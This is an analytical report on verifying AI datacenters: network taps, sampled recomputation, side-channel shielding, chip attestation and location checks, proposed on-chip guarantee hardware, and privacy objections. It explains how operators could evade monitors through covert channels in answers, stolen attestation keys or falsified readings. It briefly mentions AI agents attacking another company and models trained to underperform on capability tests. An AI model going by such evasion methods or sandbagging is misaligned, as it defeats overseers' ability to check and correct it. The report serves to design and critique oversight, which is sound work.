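Attackers usually have the advantage in computer security, because a company defending its secrets has to stop every attack. An operator trying to cheat loses that advantage, since it has to evade every check and a single failure exposes it. The verifier can keep adding different kinds of checks, each imperfect, until cheating is no longer worth the risk.

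An operator could improve its odds by buying the same equipment, practising on it in private, and attempting only attacks that had worked reliably. But the real site would also have guards, surprise inspections and other sensors, and an attack would have to get past all of them every time.

The reasoning fails when the violator does not care about being caught. An operator might think that one secret training run would give it such an advantage that later penalties no longer mattered. The threat of losing a licence may also not deter AI agents acting on their own. Taps would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face in July 2026, and hashes do not set off an alarm. But the taps would have committed OpenAI to a full record of the traffic its agents sent through the tapped links, which investigators could have demanded afterwards.

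### How few records the verifier has to check

Recomputing every answer would take roughly a second datacenter. Random checks make that unnecessary if cheating takes many records. Suppose the verifier checks a fraction q of all records, and the operator's violation produces k forbidden ones. Each forbidden record has a chance of 1 − q of escaping the check, so the chance of catching at least one is

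1 − (1 − q)^k

If the verifier checks one record in a thousand (q = 0.001), it has a 63% chance of catching a violation that spans 1,000 records and a 99.3% chance of catching one that spans 5,000. The formula holds only if the operator cannot predict which records will be checked and the check can identify a forbidden record. The commitments help with the first condition because they fix the records before the verifier chooses which ones to check.

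Cankaya uses the same arithmetic to estimate what share of records could be forbidden if every check comes back clean. After 3,000 clean checks, a verifier can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the records are forbidden. This holds whether the site produced a million records or a trillion, much as an opinion poll needs about the same number of people in a small country as in a large one.

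A regulator that checks only a small share of answers may still have to check a large number. Cankaya's reference fleet of 200,000 chips handles about 17 billion requests a day, so Northfield's 20,000 might handle 1.7 billion. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one answer from a misuse that needs only 3,000, the regulator would have to check 0.1% of the day's answers, or 1.7 million. That may still be feasible. If checking an answer takes as much computation as producing it, the work would occupy about 20 chips.

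Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a computation was correct without revealing the data, so they might eventually remove the need for a sealed room. They still take a lot of computing power, and Cankaya treats them as a second option for when they improve.

### Hidden messages in ordinary answers

Recomputation works best if an honest rerun gives exactly the same answer, and AI chips do not guarantee that. They round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Occasionally, this changes which word the model picks. If the verifier allows small differences, a dishonest operator can use them to send a hidden message.

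The fingerprinting paper describes this as the largest remaining leak by far. It estimates that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens per second, this comes to 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. With Northfield's 20,000 chips, it would take about 23 days. Both figures assume that the site runs at full capacity and that the operator controls every answer, so real leaks should be slower, though still much too fast for a regulator to ignore.

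Exact recomputation would close most of this gap. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that a verifier can reproduce answers on NVIDIA hardware bit for bit if the operator avoids one class of operations whose order varies from run to run. The operator has to record the type of chip, the exact model, the software, how it divided the model among chips, and how many requests it processed together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has removed the need to record that number for its V4 model, whose software gives the same result however many requests it processes together.

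The verifier can rerun the operator's computation on a different kind of chip, using software that imitates the original chip's rounding. Cankaya has demonstrated this for Qwen3 4B, a model far smaller than those a regulator would care about most. Nobody has yet tuned the software for speed. Training is harder to verify than inference because each step starts from the state the previous step left, so a verifier can rerun a step only if the operator has saved that state.

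### Closing the side channels

Hashes and recomputation cover only the traffic that passes through a tap. An operator might get information out by another route, leaving the verifier no record of the hidden work to sample. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) examines the possible routes, including radio waves, sound, electrical signals in power cables or cooling water, concealed optical fibres, and people who carry devices in and out.

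MIRI does not try to block every last bit. It aims to hold the leak to a few kilobits per second, which would make the defences much cheaper. The reasoning starts from the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which limits how much information a channel can carry:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the maximum rate in bits per second, B is the bandwidth, or range of frequencies available, S is the signal strength and N is the noise strength. A verifier can reduce C by weakening the signal or adding noise. To limit a channel with a billion hertz of bandwidth to one kilobit per second, it has to make the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise.

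Several measures can achieve this together. In the example design, a sheet-metal enclosure surrounds each group of eight racks, filters clean the power cables, and gaps or tanks interrupt the pipes and metal that could carry sound. Jammers fill the enclosure with random noise. The verifier knows the noise pattern and can subtract it from its sensor readings, but the operator cannot. Any signal the operator keeps quiet enough to escape the sensors therefore gets lost in the noise. Inspectors also look for hardware that has no reason to be there.

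The remaining leak is so slow that copying out a large model would take years. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 trillion bits, which would take about 250 years to leak at one kilobit per second and about 50 years at five. Even a much smaller model, with 70 billion parameters, would take over three years at the faster rate.

Those figures are reassuring about stolen or smuggled models but less so about hidden use. One kilobit per second adds up to almost 11 megabytes a day, or close to two million words of plain text, so an operator could leave a secret model in place and still get a great many of its answers out. The fingerprinting paper acknowledges the danger that a site could do secret work and send out the results slowly, and says that verifiers need other checks on what the chips are doing. One is to tap the internal links. Another is to wipe the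 machines' memory regularly so that no secret model survives there, although Amodo's *Memory Wipes* found this slow.

MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of eight racks, or about 0.1 to 0.5% of what the racks cost. A site with 20,000 chips in racks of this type would have about 35 such groups, so its parts would cost $1.2 million to $5.3 million. These figures leave out guards and inspections, which would probably account for more of the system's cost than the parts. Racks cost about $4 million each, so taking ten apart to search for hidden devices could put $40 million of equipment at risk each time.

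All of these numbers come from three weeks of research without a prototype. MIRI expects that governments would want to build a prototype and attack it before relying on the design. MIRI is least certain about the price of the power filters, which firms now make mostly by hand and to order.

### When the verifier is a domestic regulator

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that a domestic regulator's needs differ substantially from a treaty body's. Most of the expensive precautions in Cankaya's design guard against threats that a domestic regulator may not face. The design assumes that the operator is a whole state working with all its companies, with the best hackers in the world and perhaps control over chip factories. Northfield, as a single company, could still tamper with a cable or bribe a technician, but it would struggle to sabotage a chip during manufacture.

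A domestic regulator could therefore buy its equipment from a supplier it trusts and relax some of the defences. It might start with the outside taps, the power filters and guards, and add the metal enclosures only if it had reason to suspect more. With its legal powers, it could also rely less on destroying racks to deter hidden devices, and could question staff and demand other records when a recomputed answer did not match.

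Even simpler equipment could be enough for some rules. Limiting how fast groups of chips can exchange data might be enough to enforce an inference-only licence, since training usually needs much faster connections than inference does. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits separated training from inference, and describes network taps as a similar but more involved approach. A speed limit would not reveal which model Northfield was running or what its customers did with it, but Northfield's licence does not require that information.

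The protections for the operator's secrets are harder to drop. A company cannot spy back on its own government, as a rival state can, and its customers may have as much to fear from a regulator that reads their conversations. The splitters and the sealed room would let the regulator learn only the agreed answer, even if its officials wanted more. Northfield would want someone independent, such as a body appointed by a court, to control a third computer in the room, because agreement among the three would prove little if the regulator had supplied or approved them all.

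Hashes are also safer to share than power readings or internal documents, because properly made hashes reveal almost nothing about the traffic behind them. Northfield's hashes could go to the regulator, a court, a legislature's audit office and a foreign government at the same time. A regulator that had come to depend on Northfield would then find it harder to suppress the evidence. If the regulator later lost interest, a court with its own copy could order Northfield to produce the matching data, and Northfield could not claim that the traffic had never existed.

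The regulator would still have to find hidden sites. Better monitoring at the declared site would give Northfield more reason to do forbidden work in its hidden warehouse. A treaty could require a foreign government to help look for such sites, but a regulator acting alone could do little about a foreign company that ran chips abroad.

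## The case for building verification into AI chips

Taps and sensors stay where inspectors install them, while a verification feature inside an AI chip would go wherever the chip went, including to Northfield's hidden warehouse. It would also sit right next to the computation. The drawback is that the regulator would have to trust evidence from a machine that Northfield owns, keeps on its own premises and can take apart.

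Chips on sale today can prove that they are genuine and show which software they started up with. Software can also estimate their rough location. Proving what a chip computed is much harder, and the hardware for it does not exist yet.

### How a chip signs for its software

Attestation begins with a secret key that the manufacturer fuses into each chip. Nobody outside the chip is supposed to learn the key, but anyone can check a signature that the chip makes with it. Gloria Z (2026) describes the remaining steps in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. As the machine starts up, it hashes each piece of software and adds the hash to a tamper-evident register. The chip then signs a report of the register's contents. A verifier checks the signature against a certificate from the manufacturer and compares the hashes with those of software it has approved.

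A trusted execution environment adds secrecy. In the common version, the chip uses keys that no software can read to encrypt data before sending it to memory, so the machine's owner sees only scrambled data. Cloud customers wanted this to protect their data from their cloud providers. Apple, Google and WhatsApp now use it in AI services to show users that the companies cannot read their requests.

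Gloria Z suggests that regulators could build on these commercial systems, since companies already have a reason to pay for them. Northfield's regulator could approve an inference program that has no code for changing a model's parameters. If every chip showed that it was running this program and nothing else, the regulator would know that Northfield was keeping to its licence without reading users' questions.

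The signature identifies the program, but the regulator still has to find out what the program does. A program that accepts new code after starting up could pass the check and then train a model. Someone therefore has to audit the source code, which may contain the developer's trade secrets. Each report also describes only one chip at one moment. If all 20,000 chips pass at noon, the regulator still doesn't know what they are running at midnight. Compute accounting would need an unbroken record from every chip and a reliable list of the chips that should be reporting.

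### Locating a chip by signal delay

A location check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and returns it, and the server measures how long this takes. If the round trip takes t seconds, the distance d between the chip and the server satisfies

d ≤ c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second.

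Suppose an exporter has permission to ship a chip to Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark there receives the chip's reply in 4 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 600 km away, which rules out Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. These figures assume that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. Light in optical fibre covers only about 200,000 km per second, which would lower the limit to 400 km, but a careful verifier uses the higher speed because a cheat might have a faster radio link.

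A cheat can delay a reply but can't make it arrive early, so a slow reply proves very little. A reply that takes 20 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 3,000 km, a range that includes Shenzhen, yet an honest chip in Kuala Lumpur could take that long if the network sent its traffic by a roundabout route. Using several landmarks can narrow the area if at least some are close to the chip.

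A fast reply shows only that something holding the chip's key was within the distance limit at that moment, not who was renting the chip, which model was on it, or whether the job was training. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that a company can use chips in another country without importing any hardware. A new American export rule deals with such remote access separately.

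The method is also too coarse to distinguish Northfield's declared site from a warehouse 30 km away, because the extra distance adds only 0.2 milliseconds to the round trip, less than the ordinary variation in many networks. The regulator would learn more from chips that didn't respond at all. If sales records gave it the serial numbers of all the chips sold to Northfield and its affiliates, and 5,000 of them never responded, it would know to look for those chips.

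### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA has developed software that estimates which country a chip is in, partly from how long the chip takes to communicate with NVIDIA's servers, according to TechInformed, citing Reuters. Customers could choose whether to install it, Wccftech reported. The company's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026.

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use the Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool lets these companies verify the identity and location of their chips when the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export control agency, audits them. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. NVIDIA will also keep visiting customers to check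 that the chips are where they should be.

The service uses a small program on each server, called an agent, to send readings such as power, temperature and utilisation to NVIDIA's cloud. NVIDIA describes a separate integrity check that runs daily or on demand. The GPU signs measurements of its firmware and configuration, and an NVIDIA service compares them with reference values and returns a pass or a fail. This check works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Northfield's H100s belong to the older Hopper generation, so they would appear in the inventory but could not be checked this way.

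Northfield's regulator would want the utilisation readings, because they could show that chips were busy during the 3.4 million hours declared idle. But the agent runs on Northfield's own servers, and its code is public. Public code lets outsiders audit the agent, but it also helps an operator write a version that sends false readings. The signature NVIDIA describes covers the integrity measurements rather than the utilisation readings.

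Customers can download an inventory report with NVIDIA's digital signature, according to the release notes for *Fleet Intelligence*. The signature proves that NVIDIA issued the report, but the report is accurate only if the agent sent accurate data. Location data has a similar weakness. In NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, customers assigned machines to locations themselves. The agent now does this, but TecnoAndroid notes that NVIDIA has not explained how it will verify location in an audit, or when the requirement starts. NVIDIA also has not disclosed any penalties for customers that fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*.

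Fleet Intelligence is a reasonable tool for finding smuggled chips, which is what NVIDIA says it is for, but it is a weak check on what an untrusted datacenter does with its chips.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of chip tracking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to detect the diversion of exported advanced AI chips. Manufacturers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

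The bill passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026 but is not yet law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last of the congressional leaders whose approval it needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the attached bill now has a good chance of becoming law.

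*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's March text of the bill, in which a "chip security mechanism" can be hardware, firmware, software or a physical measure, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism and would have up to a year after enactment to require it. It could choose audits and satisfy the text without anyone changing a chip. Rehman argues that audits should be random or at very short notice, because an owner who knows the date can move the chips beforehand.

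The dispute over feasibility has mostly concerned the strictest option, requiring chips to answer location pings. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). NVIDIA did not comment on Foster's account, but its decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it harder to argue that no kind of tracking is practical.

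The act does less to help a government oversee its own companies. It covers only exported chips, so it could help the US government locate machines that American companies run abroad, but it would not cover Northfield's site or warehouse if they were in the United States.

### A processor that watches the chip

To learn what a chip has been doing, a regulator needs something that observes the work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the most complete design, called flexHEG. It would put the AI chip, its memory and a second "guarantee processor" inside one tamper-proof enclosure. All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could also read part of the chip's internal state.

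The guarantee processor would sign claims about the work. Processors in different enclosures could combine their claims into one statement about a job spread over thousands of chips, for example that a model took fewer than a given number of operations to train. The verifier would see this statement but not the exact count or the developer's methods. The processors could also sign a claim that nobody had ever trained a model above some limit on a particular set of chips.

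That would suit Northfield's licence well. At the end of the month, its 20,000 chips could jointly certify that none of them had trained anything, including during the idle hours. The regulator would not need the logs or a second set of machines to recompute answers. But the guarantee processor would still have to recognise training, which a developer could try to disguise. Petrie and colleagues warn that automatic tests of what a model can do face a similar problem, because developers might train models to underperform and nobody knows how to rule that out reliably.

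Any attempt to open the enclosure would wipe the secret keys, so the chip could no longer sign anything. The mechanism could also be designed to blow microscopic fuses, destroying the AI chip. The guarantee processor might enforce rules as well as report on them, for instance by refusing to run a large job without a current licence. The chip's owner alone, or a group of states acting together, could set those rules.

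Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be. They hope that much of the development will be paid for anyway, because companies want to protect their models from theft and the United States wants to enforce its export controls. When they wrote in April 2025, NVIDIA's protected mode did not yet cover jobs that ran on several GPUs, though the company had suggested that its next generation would.

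### What is ready and what is not

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a taxonomy by the computer scientist Samar Ansari, sorts 20 mechanisms by whether they monitor, verify or enforce. It rates each on a four-point scale:

- Currently deployable: a working prototype or commercial system exists.
- Near-term: engineers could build it without fundamental research.
- Requires R&D: it is technically plausible but has no working prototype.
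- Speculative: it is a concept without a clear way to build it.

The five monitoring mechanisms get lower readiness ratings as the measurement moves into the chip, and two of them get a split rating.

| Mechanism | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' usage and billing records | Currently deployable | They omit companies' own machines and do not add up use across providers |
| Software that recognises training | Currently deployable if operators cooperate, otherwise near-term | Nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate disguise |
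| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Customers can divide their work among providers |
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI | It cannot separate AI from other heavy computing by itself |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D | No working prototype exists |

To verify a treaty, governments would most need on-chip counting, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and enforcement inside the hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that these are also the least mature mechanisms. A domestic regulator is better placed because it can combine the mechanisms available now with warrants and audits.

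There are several ways to count operations on a chip. One proposal would scatter up to 10,000 small security blocks across it, each with a usage allowance that runs down as the chip works. At 40,000 transistors a block, they would take up 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. Another proposal, the guarantee processor, would be easier to protect physically but would create a single point of failure. Nobody has published how much it would slow the chip. The cheapest option would adapt counters that H100s already contain, but these offer the least protection against cheating because they were designed for debugging and firmware can reach them. The taxonomy suggests using these counters first for domestic regulation of cooperative companies, which would not cover untrusted operators.

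According to an estimate cited in the taxonomy, leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop full on-chip mechanisms, and deploying them widely enough would take another four years. If work began in early 2027, the mechanisms would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. By then, chip production may no longer be concentrated in a few firms that governments can easily regulate.

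The wait would be less serious if the world's stock of chips kept growing quickly. If total computing capacity doubled every year, chips from the latest two years would make up three quarters of it, and new features would soon cover most of it. But a violator would use the older chips in the remaining quarter, so a regulator would need to track those chips, have operators retire them, or monitor them with external equipment.

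### The owner has the chip

A cloud customer mostly fears that the provider's software or staff will access its data. But a regulator has to consider an owner who can spend months alone with the machine, using probes and a soldering iron.

Protected environments have a poor record against determined attackers. In 2018, an attack called Foreshadow extracted signing keys from SGX, Intel's early version of the technology. In October 2025, another attack, TEE.fail, used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between processors and memory in recent Intel and AMD servers. It recovered attestation keys that let an attacker pass off unprotected NVIDIA GPUs as protected ones. Intel and AMD treat physical attacks like TEE.fail as outside what these products are meant to stop.

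An owner with a stolen key can sign false reports, and can defeat a location check by keeping the key near the landmark while the chip is somewhere else. This is a serious objection to relying on today's chips alone, but it is somewhat weaker if the regulator knows which key belongs to which machine. H100s usually sit eight to a server, so an operator falsifying reports for 5,000 of them might have to open 625 servers without an inspector or a technician noticing. If many machines shared one stolen identity, the duplicates would be easy to spot.

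*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the hardware does not have to be impossible to break into. Nuclear inspectors rely on seals that show when someone has opened a container, and chips could meet the same standard. An enclosure that wiped its keys would stop reporting, and the regulator could send someone to look. That may be enough for a domestic operator, which could lose its licence over a broken seal. There would also be false alarms, because hardware fails and technicians open servers to repair them. The regulator would have to replace or reseal chips quickly, or operators would soon learn to blame a fault whenever a chip stopped reporting.

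### Trusting the maker, and fearing the off-switch

Attestation also moves trust from the operator to the manufacturer. NVIDIA makes the chips, issues the certificates and runs the service that checks whether a GPU passes. It could vouch for a false configuration, by mistake or because the US government ordered it to. An American regulator may find this acceptable, because it has legal power over NVIDIA. A regulator in Norway or Chile would have to trust both NVIDIA and the US government. NVIDIA would also have a conflict of interest, because it would be checking its own customers.

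Buyers, by contrast, worry that a chip that reports on them could also shut itself down. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged back doors in its H20 chip. NVIDIA denied the allegation and argued that a built-in kill switch would help hackers. When it described its location software, it again said there was no kill switch, according to Wccftech. A hidden off-switch would be dangerous even if whoever controlled it meant well, since anyone who stole the codes could disable a hospital's computers as well as a forbidden training run.

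The flexHEG design addresses only part of this fear. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. But they also suggest that the guarantee processor could block the chip unless it received a firmware update about every three months. Whoever approves the updates could then stop the chips by withholding one. Requiring several parties to approve each update protects against a rogue update but gives more parties a chance to block a necessary one.

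A regulator can avoid much of the problem by asking only for verification. A chip that signs a record of its work does not also need a shutdown mechanism, and a domestic regulator already has other ways to stop Northfield. The case for building enforcement into the chip is stronger when the target is a state or a terrorist group that does not fear punishment.

### Could rivals trust the same chip?

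Cankaya doubts that rival states can build a chip that both would trust, because nobody can rule out hidden flaws. Petrie and colleagues are more hopeful. They would publish the entire design so that every party could audit it, and let each party monitor the supply chain to its own satisfaction.

If the chip's design were open, experts from both countries could search the same circuits and firmware for mistakes, and neither would have to accept a company's assurances about them. An open design would not show that the chip in a particular enclosure matched the published one. To check that, the parties would have to watch the factory closely or take finished chips apart, and a chip that has been taken apart cannot go into a datacenter. They could test a random sample, but they might miss the sabotage if only a few chips had been altered.

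Gloria Z is optimistic about trusted execution environments but thinks their biggest problem is that hardware is hard to audit. Commercial demand may not solve this. Users of private AI services want evidence that the company cannot read their messages, but most will trust what the chip maker says about the chip. Companies therefore have a reason to pay for audits of their software, but much less reason to develop ways of inspecting finished chips.

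On present evidence, Cankaya's view is the safer basis for a treaty that governments want within a few years. It matters less for domestic regulation, because Northfield already trusts NVIDIA's chips with its customers' data and the regulator can choose a manufacturer it trusts. If Northfield and the regulator accept the same manufacturer, they can use a common chip, whether or not rival states could ever do the same.

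## The case against continuous monitoring

Even if Northfield and its regulator agreed on a chip they both trusted, they could still disagree about whether to monitor it around the clock. Opponents of continuous monitoring mostly accept that some of the equipment could work, but they object to what it would reveal and to the power it would give whoever controls it.

Many critics of continuous monitoring were responding to Plan A, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *AI 2040* presents the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. *Introducing Plan A*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains that the United States and China would slow AI down together. They would move nearly all AI chips into licensed datacenters that each side can audit, and they would raise a shared limit on what models can do. Eventually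 either government could halt the chips. Plan A is a treaty, but many of its critics worry about what a government could do to its own companies and citizens, so much of their criticism also applies to domestic regulation.

### More assurance, less secrecy

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the information that proves compliance also exposes weaknesses. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, develops the idea. An agreement has to reveal enough for each side to detect a serious violation, but not so much that the other side gains a military advantage. Let T_min be the least transparency that would expose a violation, and T_max the most that a state can afford to give. A deal is possible only when

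T_min ≤ T_max

New technology can move either limit.

| Change in technology | Effect on the chance of a deal |
|---|---|
| States see more from outside, for example by satellite | Better, because nobody has to reveal anything extra |
| The inspected side can control and check what a monitor collects | Better, because T_max rises |
| Violations become easier to hide | Worse, because T_min rises |
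| Unrelated secrets become easier to hide | Better, because T_max rises |

Vaynman calls the inspected side's ability to control and check what a monitor collects "demonstrable control". A fixed camera allows a lot of this control, since the two sides can agree on its resolution and where it points. A human inspector allows much less, because the inspected side can choose the route and confiscate the notes but can't stop the inspector from looking around or find out what the inspector remembers. By this measure, whole-lab inspection is about the most revealing arrangement anyone has proposed for AI.

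Vaynman expected agreements to be less likely when states use AI for monitoring. AI analyses more data faster, but states keep their algorithms secret, so the inspected side cannot tell what an algorithm might extract from data that looks harmless.

Evidence of compliance is sometimes secret information. A list of military bases that helps inspectors do their work would also help an enemy choose targets. This is less of a problem for the largest datacenters, which have already been identified in satellite images, but a list of smaller sites would reveal more.

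Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception*, examine how a technology's civilian uses complicate arms control. In *Proving the Negative*, an article in War on the Rocks, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, takes two examples from their work. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may be full of commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. Daley places AI datacenters somewhere between the two. The datacenters are conspicuous, but one cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research and military programmes.

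### How doubt feeds on itself

Daley's test case is an agreement under which the United States and China declare every training run above a set size in advance. To check the declarations, each side would want the other's chip inventories, utilisation figures and network traffic. From these it could also learn how quickly the other side can mobilise its computers, and which sites do national security work. Daley expects a feedback loop:

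1. Each side fears what the other might infer from its data, so it restricts the data.
2. With less data, each side has more doubt about whether the other is complying.
3. Domestic opponents of the agreement point to the doubt and demand stricter verification.
4. Stricter verification requires more access, which makes both sides more afraid of spying.

Better AI analysis can recover some of the certainty lost when one side restricts the data it shares, but it also makes the remaining data more revealing. A series of summary reports, for example, could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. The inspected side also has to consider what future AI systems might find in data the other side has stored. More capable monitoring can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

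No instrument can settle how much doubt is acceptable. In 1963, when the superpowers were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but neither side derived its number from seismology. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspectors. Opponents of a full ban also argued that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavern. This was physically possible, but its practicality depended on assumptions about geology and construction, and each camp could emphasise the ones that suited it. Daley expects similar disputes over what size of hidden training run a monitor must detect, and how soon.

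The loop should be weaker when a government oversees its own companies. Northfield's regulator does not need the company's consent, only a system that legislators and courts will accept, and the two are not preparing for war with each other. But the regulator might use the data for other purposes, such as bargaining over the price of computing for government departments. Northfield would raise such worries with legislators, and if it persuaded them to reduce the data collected, it could then complain that the monitoring verified too little to justify its cost.

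### Separating the signal from the secret

Daley's partial remedy is to require "filterability", meaning that the evidence of compliance can be separated from everything else, both technically and in how institutions handle it. The inspected party should also be able to verify what the monitor collected, what the verifier kept and who the verifier shared it with. Designers would have to state what their system could reveal beyond compliance, test whether repeated questions or combination with other data would reveal more, and limit how long anyone stores the results.

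Cankaya's design already meets part of this requirement, because Northfield can check what leaves both the tap and the sealed room. Repeated questions are harder to deal with. Suppose a chip will certify that a training run used fewer operations than a number the verifier chooses. One answer reveals little, but if the verifier halves the remaining range with each question, ten answers shrink the original range by a factor of 1,024 and reveal the developer's secret figure quite precisely. The parties would therefore have to fix the threshold beforehand, or at least limit and record the questions.

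Daley considers it conjecture that filterability would hold against a hostile state. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks in only six narrow verification tasks, not in a whole verification regime. The rules for a monitor also cannot limit what intelligence agencies infer by combining its results with satellite images and job advertisements.

Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, are more optimistic. They argue that governments currently have to choose between giving up oversight and intruding on privacy, and that verification hardware would remove this dilemma. For example, a developer could prove that a model had passed a safety test without giving an auditor the model. They compare the hardware to the odometer, which let sellers of used cars prove how far a car had travelled. An odometer records distance but not where the driver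 went, so the comparison fits rules about quantities better than rules about the purpose of a computation, which is closer to where the driver went.

The hardware also has to be developed first. Ammann and Dalrymple propose a public programme of about $30 million over three years to produce a mature prototype, which industry would then develop further. Petrie and colleagues hoped that commercial demand would pay for much of the work, but Ammann and Dalrymple think companies are unlikely to do it alone or in time. For now, a government that wants to monitor operators still faces the choice that the hardware is meant to remove.

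### Conversations in the records

A datacenter's traffic also contains what people say to AI models. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, objects that optical taps would give governments access to these conversations as readable text. If businesses and political campaigns do most of their work with AI, as the scenario predicts, a government could read almost anything. The critique compares this to giving the state access to every file on a person's computer.

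Plan A provides for "zero data retention", under which AI companies do not store users' questions and answers. But the critic says it limits the full guarantee to computing power equivalent to 100,000 H100s worldwide. Another 100 million could run with a partial guarantee and 100 billion with none. If the world used all three allowances, about one chip in a million would have the full guarantee. The critic adds that the plan has elaborate means of stopping governments from leaving the agreement but almost no means of making them respect privacy.

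One of the plan's authors replied that surveillance would be worse without the plan, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI. The author also said the plan would still work with a much larger share of computing under zero retention. But the author accepted that governments might adopt the plan and then drop its privacy rules.

Civil liberties advocates have a related worry. Guariglia (2026), in a statement for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, points out that privacy long depended on the high cost of following anyone, and that AI removes much of that cost. Guariglia was discussing AI analysis by governments rather than monitors in datacenters, but the point applies to both. A person reading one request per second would need 54 years to read the 1.7 billion requests that Northfield might handle in a day, while an AI system could search them all.

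Alexander responds in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that such surveillance already exists. OpenAI had banned a mass shooter's account months before the shooter killed eight people in Canada in February 2026. About a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the police, and managers had decided against it. Alexander is right that chats are not private now. But the case also supports the critics, because it shows that once records exist, a tragedy creates pressure to hand over more of them. After the ban became public, a Canadian minister summoned OpenAI to discuss when it should report users.

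Engineering could meet much of the privacy objection. A regulator can't read conversations from the hashes that Cankaya's taps produce. But the operator has to keep the underlying traffic for later checks, which conflicts with zero retention, and a thief could steal the stored conversations or a court could order their release. As a compromise, the regulator could draw its random sample each day, after Northfield had sent the hashes. If it checked 0.1% of the answers, Northfield would keep 1.7 million and could delete the rest. The chance of catching a violation that day would be the same, but nobody could later re-examine the deleted traffic with better software or after a scandal.

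How much of users' conversations a monitor needs to read depends on the rule it enforces. Northfield's inference-only licence could be enforced with power readings and limits on the connections between chips, without reading any conversations. But to enforce a ban on using models for fraud, some program has to read what people wrote. A sealed room can keep officials from reading it too, but the government could still add offences to the list the program searches for.

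### Who controls the monitors

The case for monitoring rests partly on the fear that companies will become too strong for governments, but some of Plan A's critics fear governments more. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would be monitored, argued that states have committed more of history's horrors than companies have. Network taps and the ability to shut down 90% of training compute would give a government new means of repression, and Krier found little in the plan to restrain it. The plan's verification is designed to catch anyone who breaks the agreement and would do little to catch a government that abuses it.

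In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project replied that the US government can already see what happens in American datacenters if it wants to. A president can also direct companies through the Defense Production Act or use export controls to stop them from releasing a model. On this view, taps would spread power by letting the public and foreign governments see what the US government already can.

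The first part of that reply is weak. California had to subpoena OpenAI for information, and if governments could easily see inside datacenters, they would have much less need for taps. A commenter on the exchange pointed out that using emergency powers also uses up a government's political capital, and that the government may lose in court. A permanent tap removes some of those obstacles, because a company knows when it has been subpoenaed and can contest it, but may never learn that an agency has searched its traffic for a new purpose.

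The second part is stronger, but it depends on who receives the information. Several proposals would divide control. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) suggests putting simple verification hardware at each site and running privacy-preserving checks in a separate datacenter that both sides verify. Daley would give the records to a technical secretariat that the parties govern jointly.

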